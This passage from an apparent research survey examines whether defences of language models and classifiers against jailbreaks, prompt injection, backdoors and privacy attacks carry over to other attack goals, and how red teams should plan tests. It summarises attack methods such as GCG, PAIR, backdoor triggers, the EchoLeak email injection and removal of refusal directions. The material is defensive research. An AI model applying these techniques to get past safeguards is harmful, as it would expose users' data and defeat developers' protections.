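| Llama 3.1 8B | Email addresses extracted | 42.9% | 37.5% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Direct requests not refused | 2.4% | 1.6% | 31.2% |
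| Gemma 2 2B | Email addresses extracted | 52.0% | 36.9% | 52.0% |

DPO improved both measures on all three models, but Safe Unlearning made Gemma answer 31.2% of direct requests for private information, up from 2.4%. Both defences targeted harmful requests, so knowing a defence's target is not enough to predict its side effects.

Testing with direct requests can also give the wrong impression. On the smallest Llama model, Safe Unlearning reduced the share of direct requests the model answered, but extraction attacks recovered more email addresses than before. The results of the two tests differed more for a released Mistral model with the same defence. The model refused every direct request with or without the defence, but the defence raised the extraction rate from 33.8% to 54.1%.

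The direct test measures how often a model refuses to give private information in a hypothetical situation. The extraction test measures how often it completes an unfinished sentence, such as "the email address of [name] is", with an exact match. The sentence sometimes follows a few real names and addresses. It looks much less like the requests a model has learned to refuse, so a model can become stricter about direct questions and still complete the sentence from memory. Training against harmful requests presumably made Mistral more likely to complete such sentences without teaching it any new addresses.

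However, the Mistral result was unusual. Safe Unlearning left the extraction rate of Vicuna, another released model, at 51.6%. For the other three released models with safety defences, the rate changed by less than 8% in relative terms. Mistral also had no matched control, so ordinary fine-tuning might have had a similar effect.

The four controls used mathematics training without a safety defence. In each case, the defence raised the affected risk more than the mathematics training did. Measured against these controls, the transfer value for harmful requests was about −0.4 after a privacy defence on the smallest Llama model and −0.3 after a fairness defence on Gemma.

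### Freezing the neurons that link two risks

To find out whether such side effects were avoidable, Meng and colleagues searched for individual neurons whose increased activity made one kind of bad reply less likely and another kind more likely. They found between 30 and 185 such neurons in each of seven selected cases.

In five of these cases, the defence increased another risk. Restoring the neurons' original activity in the defended model reversed 21.5% to 94.8% of that increase, while doing the same for random neurons from the same layers reversed at most 3.5%. These percentages are based on the probability of a single telltale word, such as "Sure" at the start of a reply to a harmful request, so they only roughly indicate the effect on whole replies.

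The researchers then repeated the defence training with the weights of those neurons frozen. The smallest Llama model had failed to refuse 37.1% of harmful requests before a privacy defence and 50.2% after it. With 83 neurons frozen, it failed to refuse 41.9%, so freezing removed 63% of the increase. Across the five cases, freezing removed between 35% and 196% of the increase, where a figure above 100% means the risk ended up lower than before the defence. In one case, freezing removed the whole increase, but that increase was only 0.9 percentage points.

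The models with frozen neurons still met the target set for the original defence, so at least part of the harm was avoidable. But none of the five defences targeted harmful requests. A developer also has to know which other risk has risen before looking for the neurons to freeze, so this method cannot prevent unmeasured side effects.

### Membership inference against robust classifiers

Research on classifiers gives clearer evidence about adversarial training itself. In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular example was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained the model on its patients' records, a correct guess can reveal that someone was a patient there.

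In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) ran this attack on networks trained with one of six robust methods. Three of the methods trained on adversarial examples, and the other three computed a guaranteed limit on the damage any allowed change could do. The attacker saw training images and new images equally often, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

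| Images | Ordinary network | Most vulnerable robust network | Ratio of advantage over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face | 55.9% | 76.1% | 4.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 57.1% | 64.5% | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 75.7% | 3.5 |

Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer when someone slightly alters a training image, but this stability extends only partly to new images. Under attack, one robust CIFAR-10 network classified 96.1% of its training images correctly but only 46.6% of new ones. An attacker can therefore alter an image and guess that it was in the training set if the network still classifies it correctly. This guess is right for 96.1% of training images and 53.4% of new ones, or 74.7% on average, close to the best result in the table. The same method fails on the ordinary network, which misclassifies altered images whether or not they were in the training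 set.

The leak grew with the amount of robust training. The attacker's best accuracy was 67.2% when Song and colleagues applied adversarial training to half the images, and 75.7% when they applied it to all of them. Allowing larger changes during training also increased the leak.

The three methods that train on adversarial examples increased the leak on all three datasets. The three methods with guarantees increased it on Yale Face, but on Fashion-MNIST they reduced the attacker's accuracy to at most 52.7%. Those networks had fitted their training images poorly, so they behaved almost the same on them as on new images. This is a bad way to protect privacy, because the networks were also less accurate.

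Song and colleagues improved both robustness and privacy by adding a training penalty that made the network process original and altered images more similarly. On Yale Face, accuracy on altered new images rose from 77.6% to 88.5%, and the attacker's accuracy fell from 68.8% to 63.1%. The attacker's advantage was still more than twice what it was against an ordinary network. Song and colleagues left open whether the conflict between robustness and privacy is fundamental.

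Li, Li and colleagues (2022) later used a better attack in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*. They point out that attacks based only on a network's confidence often miss the unusual examples it has memorized most strongly. They used LiRA, which trains many similar networks with and without an example and checks which group the target network resembles. They measured the share of training images it identified when it mistook only one in a thousand new images for training images. On CIFAR-10, this share was 8.2% for ordinary training and 23.8% for standard adversarial training, but only 10.6% for a variant called AWP. The AWP figure varied by about 3.5 points between networks, so it was barely distinguishable from the figure for ordinary training. Li and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can increase memorization, but that a more robust network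 does not necessarily reveal more about its training data.

In *SoK*, a different survey from the one on injection techniques, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan suggest that defences affect other risks mainly by changing how much a model overfits or memorizes. A classifier has memorized an example if it is much more likely to label the example correctly when its training data included that example. The memorization score is the difference between the two probabilities, so a probability of 0.9 with the example and 0.2 without it gives a score of 0.7. Memorization explains membership inference well, but it explains less about why Gemma answers more requests for private information, which could come from weaker refusal without any change in what the model remembers.

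A similar leak from a language model would concern the examples used in its adversarial training. These are often harmful requests that researchers wrote, and their presence in the training data may not be sensitive. The risk would be greater if the travel company trained its assistant on real customers' conversations.

### Backdoors and stolen models

A side effect can also reverse or disappear when the attacker puts in more effort. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) tested whether a privacy defence also protected a language model against a backdoor. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds examples to the training data that make the model misbehave whenever a chosen trigger appears. The trigger was the meaningless word "cf", and the model was a 3-billion-parameter Llama that classified short texts.

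The defence, DP-SGD, limits how much each training example can change the model and adds noise. With 67 poisoned examples among about 67,000, the trigger worked 98.9% of the time without the defence and 2.0% with its strictest setting. Despite the defence, it worked 50.2% of the time with 673 poisoned examples and 98.6% with 3,367. Many poisoned examples push the model in the same direction, so limiting each one separately no longer helps. The strictest setting also lowered ordinary accuracy by up to 7.6 percentage points.

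A test with 67 poisoned examples would suggest almost complete protection, while a test with 3,367 would suggest none. Waheed and colleagues also cite earlier work in which private training made models easier to poison, so the effect can go either way depending on the setting. Their backdoor experiment doesn't show how adversarial training would affect backdoors.

Adversarial training was also tested against two other attacks on classifiers. In the first, the attacker tried to infer people's race or sex, and the results were inconclusive. In the second, the attacker tried to copy the model by training another model on its answers. On a set of face photographs, stronger adversarial training raised the agreement between the copy and the original from 88% to nearly 100%. But it also made the original less accurate, and the share of their matching answers that were correct fell from 84% to 66%.

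### Keeping an answer that should change

Robust training usually assumes that the attacker's changes leave the right answer the same. An invariance attack changes the input so that the right answer is different, and a robust model can fail by keeping its old answer. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) found that classifiers trained to withstand small changes were more vulnerable to these attacks than undefended ones.

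Suppose we describe an image of a digit by two numbers, its brightness and the length of one stroke. The digit is a 5 if the stroke length is at least 10 and a 3 otherwise. If the stroke length is 8, raising the brightness by 3 leaves the digit unchanged, while lengthening the stroke by 2 turns it into a 5. A network trained to keep its answer under every change of up to 3 resists the brightness attack, but it still answers "3" after the longer stroke has turned the digit into a 5. Training with a limit of 1 doesn't force this mistake, but it gives no protection against the brightness change.

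No single limit works for this image, because the harmless change is larger than the one that alters the answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) proves that this conflict arises whenever the distance measure does not match people's judgement in this way. A measure that always matched would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because one could use it to classify any image by finding the nearest labelled example.

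Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a network that classifies handwritten digits. The network had a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could move it from the correct original label. They then altered images within that limit to make people see a different digit. The network's label matched the human labellers' on 60% of the images altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand. People saw a new digit in 88% of the hand-altered images, which is about how often the network was wrong. The guarantee held, so the network kept its original label even when the digit had changed.

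The effect was smaller with a tighter limit. At 0.3 per pixel, people labelled only 26% of the hand-altered images differently from the originals. But even networks trained to resist changes of less than 0.1 were more vulnerable to invariance attacks than undefended ones.

Language models can also learn to ignore too much. For example, the large Llama model trained with SecAlign ignored the user's own request. Consistency training could cause a similar problem by teaching a model to ignore additions to a prompt. If a traveller adds that they hold a diplomatic passport, a different visa rule may apply, but the model could still give the ordinary one.

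### Making a model refuse its own users

Over-refusal is a nuisance for ordinary users, and attackers can also exploit it. Suppose a hotel's competitor posts a review of the hotel that contains a question about making explosives. If a travel assistant rejects any conversation containing such text, it will stop summarizing that hotel's reviews for everyone. The attacker's objective is denial of service, and the attack succeeds when the model refuses a legitimate task.

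An attacker can try to cause a refusal by planting a command, such as PISmith's instruction to pretend that the system has broken down, or by planting text that looks dangerous but contains no command. Training a model to ignore commands in outside data should help against the first attack. Stronger refusal training could make the second attack easier.

Jailbreak training might make it easier for an attacker to cause refusals. Geiping and colleagues had to search for strings that maximized refusals. After the jailbreak training by Irpan and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about a quarter of harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks. An attacker who could wrap a customer's request in similar text might therefore block a similar share of requests without any search. This estimate is rough because the harmless requests were a fixed test set that nobody had designed to cause refusals.

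A defence designed for a different purpose can also cause over-refusal. Meng and colleagues found that erasing private data from one released Llama 2 model raised the share of harmless requests it refused from 10.5% to 21.5%. They do not report this measure for safety defences, where the problem seems most likely, because they count over-refusal as part of the safety category.

Separate filters can make the damage worse. If a filter responds to an attack hidden in an email with an empty reply, like those Claude Fable 5 often gave in Reco's tests, the attack fails but the sender can still stop the assistant from completing the user's task. The same problem also occurs without an attack when assistants read many documents. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents and blocks the whole task each time, a task with 20 documents fails about 18% of the time ($1-0.99^{20}$).

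Developers can reduce over-refusal by training on harmless requests that look forbidden, as IH-Challenge did. When text from a third party looks suspicious, refusing the whole task is usually the wrong response. An assistant summarizing reviews, for example, could leave out a suspicious one and summarize the others. SecPO trained a model to continue the user's task in this way without making it worse at ordinary agent tasks.

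A filter could also check each document separately and remove only those it flags. An attacker could then get their own review removed, but not other people's. This defence would work less well if the attacker could add text to a document the user needs, such as a shared contract.

### Which conflicts are unavoidable?

Some negative transfer is unavoidable because two objectives require opposite replies to the same input. Suppose an attacker and a novelist send the assistant an identical request for a poisoning scene, and the assistant knows nothing else about them. It can only refuse or give full instructions, and it refuses with probability $p$. Then

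$$\text{harmful compliance}=1-p,\qquad \text{wrongful refusal}=p.$$

The rates of harmful compliance and wrongful refusal always add up to 100%. Training that raises the probability of refusal, $p$, from 0.6 to 0.9 reduces harmful compliance from 40% to 10% but raises wrongful refusal from 60% to 90%. More data with the same two replies cannot improve both rates.

The conflict is avoidable if the inputs differ in a way the model can detect. A model can ignore a command in the hotel's email and follow the same command from the customer, because the sources differ. If training makes it ignore both, the cause is probably the choice of examples. The frustration training by Gautam and colleagues made a model comply with more harmful requests. Including examples of harmful requests under the same pressure might have prevented this.

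A developer can test whether a conflict is avoidable by changing the training method or adding examples of the opposite case. If the intended protection stays and the other risk falls, the conflict was avoidable. The frozen neurons and the improved Yale Face network both passed a version of this test, although the network still leaked more than an ordinary one. The invariance conflict is unavoidable only while developers use one fixed distance measure for every image. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that data augmentation, which adds altered training images with correct labels, could help a network learn which changes should affect its output and which should not.

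Even when two requests are identical, a developer may be able to avoid the conflict by allowing more kinds of reply. For example, the assistant could write the poisoning scene but leave out the substance and the dose. That would give the novelist a usable scene without giving the attacker instructions.

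## Do defences that need no attack examples carry over better?

Adversarial training normally depends on examples of attacks, so it may not protect against attacks unlike those examples. Several defences need no attack examples. Some disturb or reroute a model's internal activity, while others give the model more time to reason or make it larger. If robustness fails to carry over to new objectives because models memorize known attacks, these defences should carry over better.

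### Attacking activations instead of inputs

Latent adversarial training leaves the input alone and changes the activations inside the network. Let $f$ be the early part of the network, which turns an input $x$ into activations at a chosen layer, and let $g$ be the late part, which turns those activations into an output. With $y$ for the correct output and $L$ for the loss, training aims for

$$\min_{f,g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

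For each example, the network first computes the activations $f(x)$. A gradient search then looks for the change $\delta$ to these activations, no larger than $\epsilon$, that makes the final output most wrong. The rest of the network runs on the changed activations, and training adjusts the weights so that the output is still correct. This repeats with the updated network. Ordinary adversarial training follows the same steps but adds $\delta$ to the input.

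Backdoors illustrate why this might help. A developer who does not know a backdoor's trigger cannot include it in the training data. But the trigger works by causing some activity inside the network, and a search over activations may find similar activity without the trigger. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested this idea on three tasks. In each, they planted eight backdoors, which they call trojans, by poisoning the training data. They then trained the model further on clean data with latent, ordinary or random perturbations. The random perturbations were a control, since they involved the same further training without an adversary.

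The image classifiers were also tested against 18 attack methods left out of training. Latent training gave the best trade-offs between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack. Its improvement in the area under the curve that plots one accuracy against the other was 68% larger than ordinary adversarial training's, both for the unseen attacks and for backdoors triggered by a patch stuck on the image. For backdoors triggered by a natural feature of the image, the advantage was only 1.5%.

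The advantage was also small for a text classifier that detected descriptions of people being injured, at 1.1% against adversarial texts written by people and 1.0% against backdoors. In this task and the next, ordinary training perturbed the vectors that represent words, so neither method used real attack texts.

In the text generation experiment, Casper and colleagues taught Llama-2-7b-chat a mixture of desirable and undesirable replies, along with eight backdoors (keywords that each triggered a string of nonsense). They then trained it only on desirable replies. With one dataset, latent training was better than ordinary training at making the model forget harmful text but worse at removing the backdoors. With another, it was better at removing the backdoors, and the two methods differed little on undesirable text. The backdoors were the same both times, so the outcome depended on the data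 used for the further training.

Only the text generation task comes close to testing a new attack objective. The 18 unseen image attacks used different methods, but all aimed to produce a wrong label. In text generation, a backdoor that produces nonsense has a different success test from an attack that elicits harmful text, and latent training had no consistent advantage on this task. The researchers also measured the probability the model assigned to the unwanted text and did not search for new attacks on the model.

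Latent and ordinary adversarial training both sometimes made models less robust. Ordinary adversarial training on small pixel changes made most versions of the image network more vulnerable to the 18 other attacks. In the language model, both kinds of training strengthened a backdoor under some settings. Random perturbations sometimes did too, so the adversarial search was not the only cause. Casper and colleagues found latent training less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and sensitive to which layer they perturbed.

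Latent training may also leave refusal easier to remove. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, erased the refusal direction from three versions of Llama 2 7B and then sent them 520 harmful requests. The version with latent training refused 16.9%, compared with 20.4% for the original and 38.1% for a version trained on perturbed word vectors. Only the gap with the word-vector version exceeds the margin of error. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the difference between harmful and harmless requests in the latent-trained model, against about 54% in the original, which gave an attacker with the weights a more concentrated target.

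### Specifying the bad output

The search that Casper and colleagues used only pushes a model away from the correct output. A targeted version pushes it towards a particular bad output $\tilde y$ by looking for

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big).$$

Training then teaches the model to give the correct output despite this push. For jailbreaks, $\tilde y$ is a harmful reply and the correct output is a refusal. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested this together with perturbed word vectors on Llama-3-8B-instruct. The table gives the attack success rates.

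| Attack | Original | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model rewrites the request (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the reply's opening words | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Gradient search for a suffix (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

Training used none of these attack methods, so robustness carried over well between methods. On an older Llama model, the defence needed over 700 times fewer passes through the network than R2D2, which trains on GCG attacks. It did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure. The untargeted search did about as well as the targeted one against some jailbreaks and much worse against others, so specifying the bad output improved protection against that output.

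Sheshadri and colleagues also weakened backdoors without knowing the triggers. They took five models in which a secret keyword unlocked harmful replies and trained them with the preference-training method DPO. DPO alone had little effect on most of the backdoors and strengthened one, but DPO with targeted perturbations greatly weakened all five. The researchers did not need the keywords because they used a separate collection of harmful text to target the perturbations. That collection would not have covered the behaviour if the keyword had made the model reveal passwords instead.

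In further experiments, the researchers made models forget the Harry Potter books or hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking, using the text to be forgotten as the target. The same technique worked for three problems, but they trained a separate model on its own data for each. They did not test whether a model trained against jailbreaks had also lost a backdoor or become less likely to reveal what it had memorized.

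Circuit breakers use a different mechanism and have a similar limitation. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, collected one set of harmful replies and another of text the model should continue to handle normally. If $h_0$ is the original model's activation on a piece of text and $h$ is the trained model's, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{break}}=\max\big(0,\cos(h_0,h)\big),\qquad L_{\text{keep}}=\lVert h_0-h\rVert.$$

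The first term applies to harmful replies. It is 1 when the activation still points in its original direction and 0 once the two directions are at right angles, at which point the term stops changing the activation. The second term applies to ordinary text and penalizes any change in the activations. Training begins with all the weight on $L_{\text{break}}$ and ends with equal weight on both. When the finished model begins a harmful reply, its activations shift to an unrelated direction, and the reply usually breaks off or turns into gibberish.

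Circuit breakers can stop a harmful reply regardless of which attack prompted it. On Mistral 7B, R2D2, which trains on GCG attacks, cut their success rate to 7.8%, but PAIR still succeeded 59.9% of the time. With circuit breakers, GCG succeeded 11.2% of the time and PAIR 23.3%. On Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers lowered the average attack success rate across ten tests from 38.1% to 3.8%.

Circuit breakers also reduced compliance with requests for harmful tool use by more than 80%, even when the software forced the model to begin with a tool call. But Zou and colleagues had added examples of harmful tool calls to the training set, so this result does not show that protection learned from chat examples extends to tool use.

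Their most relevant experiment divided the harmful replies into six categories and trained a separate model on each. Each model was best protected against the category it was trained on. Protection against other categories depended largely on how similar they were to that one, and training on broad categories such as illegal activities carried over further than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime. The categories are all topics within one objective, so protection would presumably weaken further when the attacker wants something other than harmful text.

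Zou and colleagues acknowledge that their method targets content a model should never produce. They say it would not stop an attacker who wants an image classifier to choose the wrong label, because no label is harmful in itself. The same applies to the travel assistant. "You do not need a visa" is correct for some travellers, so a developer cannot simply train the model to break off whenever it starts to say so. Zou and colleagues suggest that circuit breakers could protect private information if the training set included it, but a password for one company's assistant does not exist yet when the developer trains the model.

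Even for harmful requests, the original tests of circuit breakers overstated their protection. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) made a few simple changes to an attack on the word vectors and reached a 100% success rate. A user cannot type such an attack, but Nasr and colleagues later also defeated circuit breakers with trained text attacks.

### Training without harmful targets or harmful requests

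Training against a fixed harmful reply can also be too narrow. If every perturbation pushes the model towards a reply that begins "Sure, here is", the model may not learn to resist a harmful reply written as program code. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore searched for many perturbations at once, without specifying what the model should write.

They added each perturbation at an early layer and measured the average shift it caused at a later one. They searched for perturbations that maximized the nuclear norm of the matrix whose columns are these shifts, which grows when the shifts are large and point in different directions. For two shifts of lengths 3 and 4, the norm is 7 if they are at right angles and 5 if they are parallel. The resulting perturbations produced different kinds of harmful reply, including role play, code and other languages.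 Training on 64 very different perturbations worked as well as training on all 512.

The benefit was clearest for jailbreaks that hide a request in code. Qwen2.5-7B's harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 23.3 before training, 18.9 to 20.2 after four earlier kinds of latent training, and 6.3 after the new one. However, its refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 5.6% to 12.5%. The search no longer requires a harmful reply, but the training still uses harmful requests and teaches the model to refuse them. All the attacks in the evaluation were jailbreaks, so the greater variety was in the form of the harmful reply, not in the attacker's goal.

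A more radical approach leaves harm out of the training. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 66 statements about personality. The model learned to agree with 45, such as "I choose words with care", and to disagree with the other 21, which expressed traits such as malice or sycophancy, while latent perturbations pushed it towards the wrong answer on each statement. The researchers then tested it on harmful requests, so this is one of the few experiments where the attack goal used in testing was absent from the adversarial training.

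| Attack | Llama 3 8B, original | Llama 3 8B, trained | Llama 2 7B, original | Llama 2 7B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 27% | 0% | 40% | 34% |
| PAIR | 25% | 3% | 15% | 11% |
| TAP | 26% | 6% | 21% | 20% |

The transfer values range from 0.77 to 1 on Llama 3, but only from 0.05 to 0.27 on Llama 2. Across six other collections of harmful requests, the trained Llama 3 handled 2.6% of the requests wrongly, down from 6.9%.

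To check whether the traits mattered, Le and colleagues trained another version of Llama 3 to give the opposite answers. TAP succeeded 38% of the time against this version, more than against the original, which suggests that the statements' content mattered. But PAIR succeeded only 3% of the time against this version too, so at least the improvement against PAIR seems to come from something other than good character.

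Over-refusal is the more serious problem. The trained Llama 3 refused 97.3% of harmless requests that had been designed to look harmful. Le and colleagues present this as an improvement on targeted latent training, which refused 99.6%, but either model would be of little use to a novelist or a chemistry teacher. Their model still answered 99% of plainly harmless requests. It had apparently become much more likely to refuse anything that resembled a harmful request, which would account for much of the protection.

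The same study includes a rare measurement of truthfulness after latent training against harmful requests. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, targeted latent training lowered Llama 3's accuracy from 37.0% to 33.2%, but raised its score from 52.4% to 56.6% under a second scoring method. The word-vector training of Xhonneux and colleagues raised accuracy to 43.0%. The results are mixed, and the questions were asked without an attacker.

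### More time to reason

Giving a model more time to reason could be a more general defence, because working out what a rule requires does not depend on the attacker's goal. Zaremba and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. In the experiment that used the same math problems with different attacker goals, they also varied how long the models reasoned.

One attack filled the passage that the models should ignore with many worked examples of the wrong behaviour. Attacks with longer passages succeeded more often, but at any length, the success rate fell towards zero as the models spent more time reasoning. This happened whether the attacker wanted the models to output 42, the correct answer plus one or the correct answer times seven. An attack in which another language model revised its attempts showed a broadly similar pattern.

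Results varied with the attacker's goal. When the attacker wanted the correct answer multiplied by seven, the attack's success rate first rose with reasoning time and then fell. Zaremba and colleagues think that a model with very little time could not resist the attack, but also could not do the extra multiplication it required. Models had the most trouble resisting attacks when the real problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy, so an attack that asks for 42 is a different test on two-digit addition than on competition mathematics.

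The improvement extended to a web page that tried to make the model output "COMPROMISED" and to an internal set of clear rules. Results were less consistent for requests for harmful help. A language model that could freely rephrase a forbidden request succeeded within a few attempts however long the target model reasoned, often by removing the malicious purpose. For example, a request for ways to plagiarize without being caught can become a question about how people did it in the past. Zaremba and colleagues argue that answering such a question may not break the target model's rules, even if an automated grader counts it as a successful attack.

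This explanation is plausible, but it makes the result hard to interpret, because the test partly measures disagreement between the grader and the rules. Results were more favourable in a test where forty human red-teamers tried to elicit violations involving sexual content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm, without knowing how long the model was reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the shortest reasoning setting and 22.6 at the longest. More reasoning can therefore help with harmful requests too, when expert judges decide what counts as a violation.

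The evidence from other models is mixed. In the 2025 agent competition, robustness had little correlation with reasoning time, but the models also differed in many other ways. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* is a better test because it varied the reasoning time within each model. The researchers cut the reasoning off at a set length or added the word "Wait" to prolong it, with limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

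Over this range, the open model QwQ-32B ignored more injected instructions (up from about 35% to 75%) and resisted more attempts to extract a secret (up from about 60% to 80%). Refusals of harmful requests changed little, and Qwen3-8B refused around 70% at every length. The prompts in the first two tests stated what the model must not do, but the model had to judge for itself which requests were harmful. A written policy might have helped there too, as it did in the instruction-hierarchy experiments, but the study did not test this. The three tests also differed in channel and data.

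Longer reasoning becomes a weakness if the attacker can read it. Suppose each token of reasoning has at least a probability $p$ of revealing something the attacker wants. Over $L$ tokens, the chance of at least one such token is at least

$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

With an invented value of $p=0.0001$, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In tests that examined the reasoning as well as the final answer, another open model, R1-Qwen-14B, fell from about 90% robust against injections to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. How much this matters depends on the attack objective. A password that appears in visible reasoning has already leaked, but a model that mentions an injected command while reasoning may still ignore it.

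Reasoning also gives attackers new options. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, leaving the model easier to attack. Models also sometimes got stuck in long, unproductive reasoning, and attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical ones. An attacker who wants to waste the travel company's computation could try to provoke this, so a defence against wrong answers may make endless output easier to cause.

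Reasoning also does not replace training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation improved robustness more in models that were already robust. Its explanation is that reasoning helps most when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. If so, reasoning could extend a model's existing protection to new combinations of familiar material, but it would help less against an attack objective that training did not cover. Zaremba and colleagues likewise say that, for reasoning to help, the model must already know the relevant rule and be able to tell instructions from data.

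### Larger models

Larger models are generally more capable, but *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) found that, without safety training, they were more robust only on some tasks. The paper mainly tested classifiers built from two families of language models, the largest more than a thousand times the size of the smallest. GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest film-review classifier and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

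The researchers then adversarially trained the classifiers against GCG, which adds an adversarial string to the end of the text. Five rounds of training reduced attack success from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. The protection also extended to BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its suffix one token at a time.

Moving the string was a harder test. When the attacker inserted it 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their robustness, while small models improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the attacker put it at the beginning, no model reliably kept its protection. Howe and colleagues ran this last test only once because it was expensive, so its exact rates are uncertain.

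Howe and colleagues call this a change of threat model, meaning that what the attacker is allowed to do changes. The attacker's goal was a wrong label throughout, so the change belongs to the first part of the split formula for risk, where the set of attacks changes and the loss stays the same. The result shows how narrowly a model can learn a defence, but it does not establish a limit on transfer between objectives. SecPO's protection carried over from text tasks to tool misuse even though the attacker's goal changed.

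Larger models needed fewer examples in adversarial training to gain the same robustness, but each round took more computation. At every model size Howe and colleagues studied, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could restore the old success rate by less than doubling theirs. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and they suggest that defenders could eventually have the advantage if this trend continues. The attacker's advantage was larger when the attack differed from the one used in training.

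## What should a red team test, and how should it divide its effort?

A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. Robustness against one attack objective only sometimes carries over to others, so the team can't test one objective thoroughly and trust the result for the rest. It has to choose which objectives to test and how many attempts to make at each.

### From assets and permissions to a list of tests

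A red team can start from what the system holds and what it is allowed to do. Suppose a company gives its employees an email assistant that searches the inbox, summarizes messages, opens attachments, and sends or deletes mail. Its assets include private mail, hidden instructions and the computation the company pays for. The team asks how an attacker could steal, damage or use up each asset, and what an attacker would do with each permission. For example, someone who can make the assistant send mail could request a payment in an employee's name.

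Suppose this produces eight objectives. Attacks could arrive in the employee's own message, the body of an incoming email or an attachment, which makes 24 combinations. The team could try each combination with a fixed set of known attacks, an automated search and human attackers, for 72 tests in all.

Some combinations are impossible or pointless. An employee can already forward or delete their own mail without an attack. An outsider who wants someone to write a scam has easier ways to get one than hiding the request in a stranger's email. Removing such cases leaves 17 combinations, or 51 tests. In the table below, harm and exposure (how easily attackers can reach the system and how much they would gain) are invented scores from 1 to 3, and priority is their product.

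| Objective | Employee's message | Incoming email | Attachment | Harm | Exposure | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward private mail to an outsider | – | test | test | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Send a fraudulent message in the employee's name | – | test | test | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Delete or hide mail | – | test | test | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Give a false summary | – | test | test | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Write scams or malware | test | – | – | 3 | 1 | 3 |
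| Refuse legitimate work | – | test | test | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Reveal the hidden instructions | test | test | test | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Write without stopping | test | test | test | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The table depends on the deployment. If a secretary's assistant can also read a director's mailbox, the secretary could use it to steal mail, so a test would replace the first dash. If the company offers the assistant to the public, many more people could ask it for malware, so the malware row's exposure rises from 1 to 3.

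Known attacks can help a red team assign the scores. *SoK*, the survey that introduced the PIAtlas catalogue, describes EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which an email could make the assistant leak data without the user clicking on anything. To get past a filter, the email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and presented them as routine steps. Incoming email deserves a high exposure score because an attacker needed only the victim's address.

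The team should test the assistant with the system prompt it will have in deployment. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, ran the same jailbreaks on seven open models and changed only the system prompt, adding ordinary personality descriptions. In 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one description made the attack more successful. The largest increase in success rate was from 2% to 58%, on Llama-2-7B. On another model, a description lowered the rate from 54% to 2%. A test without the deployment prompt can therefore overstate or understate the assistant's robustness.

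### Which classifications separate goals from methods?

Published classifications can reveal objectives that the team has missed, but some mix what attackers want with how they get it. NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates the two. It classifies attacks on generative models by objective (availability, integrity, privacy or misuse) and, separately, by whether the attacker controls training data, the model, the queries sent to it, or resources it reads, such as web pages. For the email assistant, the queries are the employee's messages, and the resources are incoming mail and attachments.

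NIST's four objectives are too broad to use as individual items in a test plan. A false summary and a fraudulent message would both count as integrity violations, yet McCauley and colleagues found models that resisted attacks seeking unauthorized actions much better than attacks seeking false reports. The taxonomy's index also lists supply-chain attacks beside the four objectives, although a supply chain is a route for an attack rather than its goal. Wang and colleagues use the same four objectives and record the attacker's technique separately.

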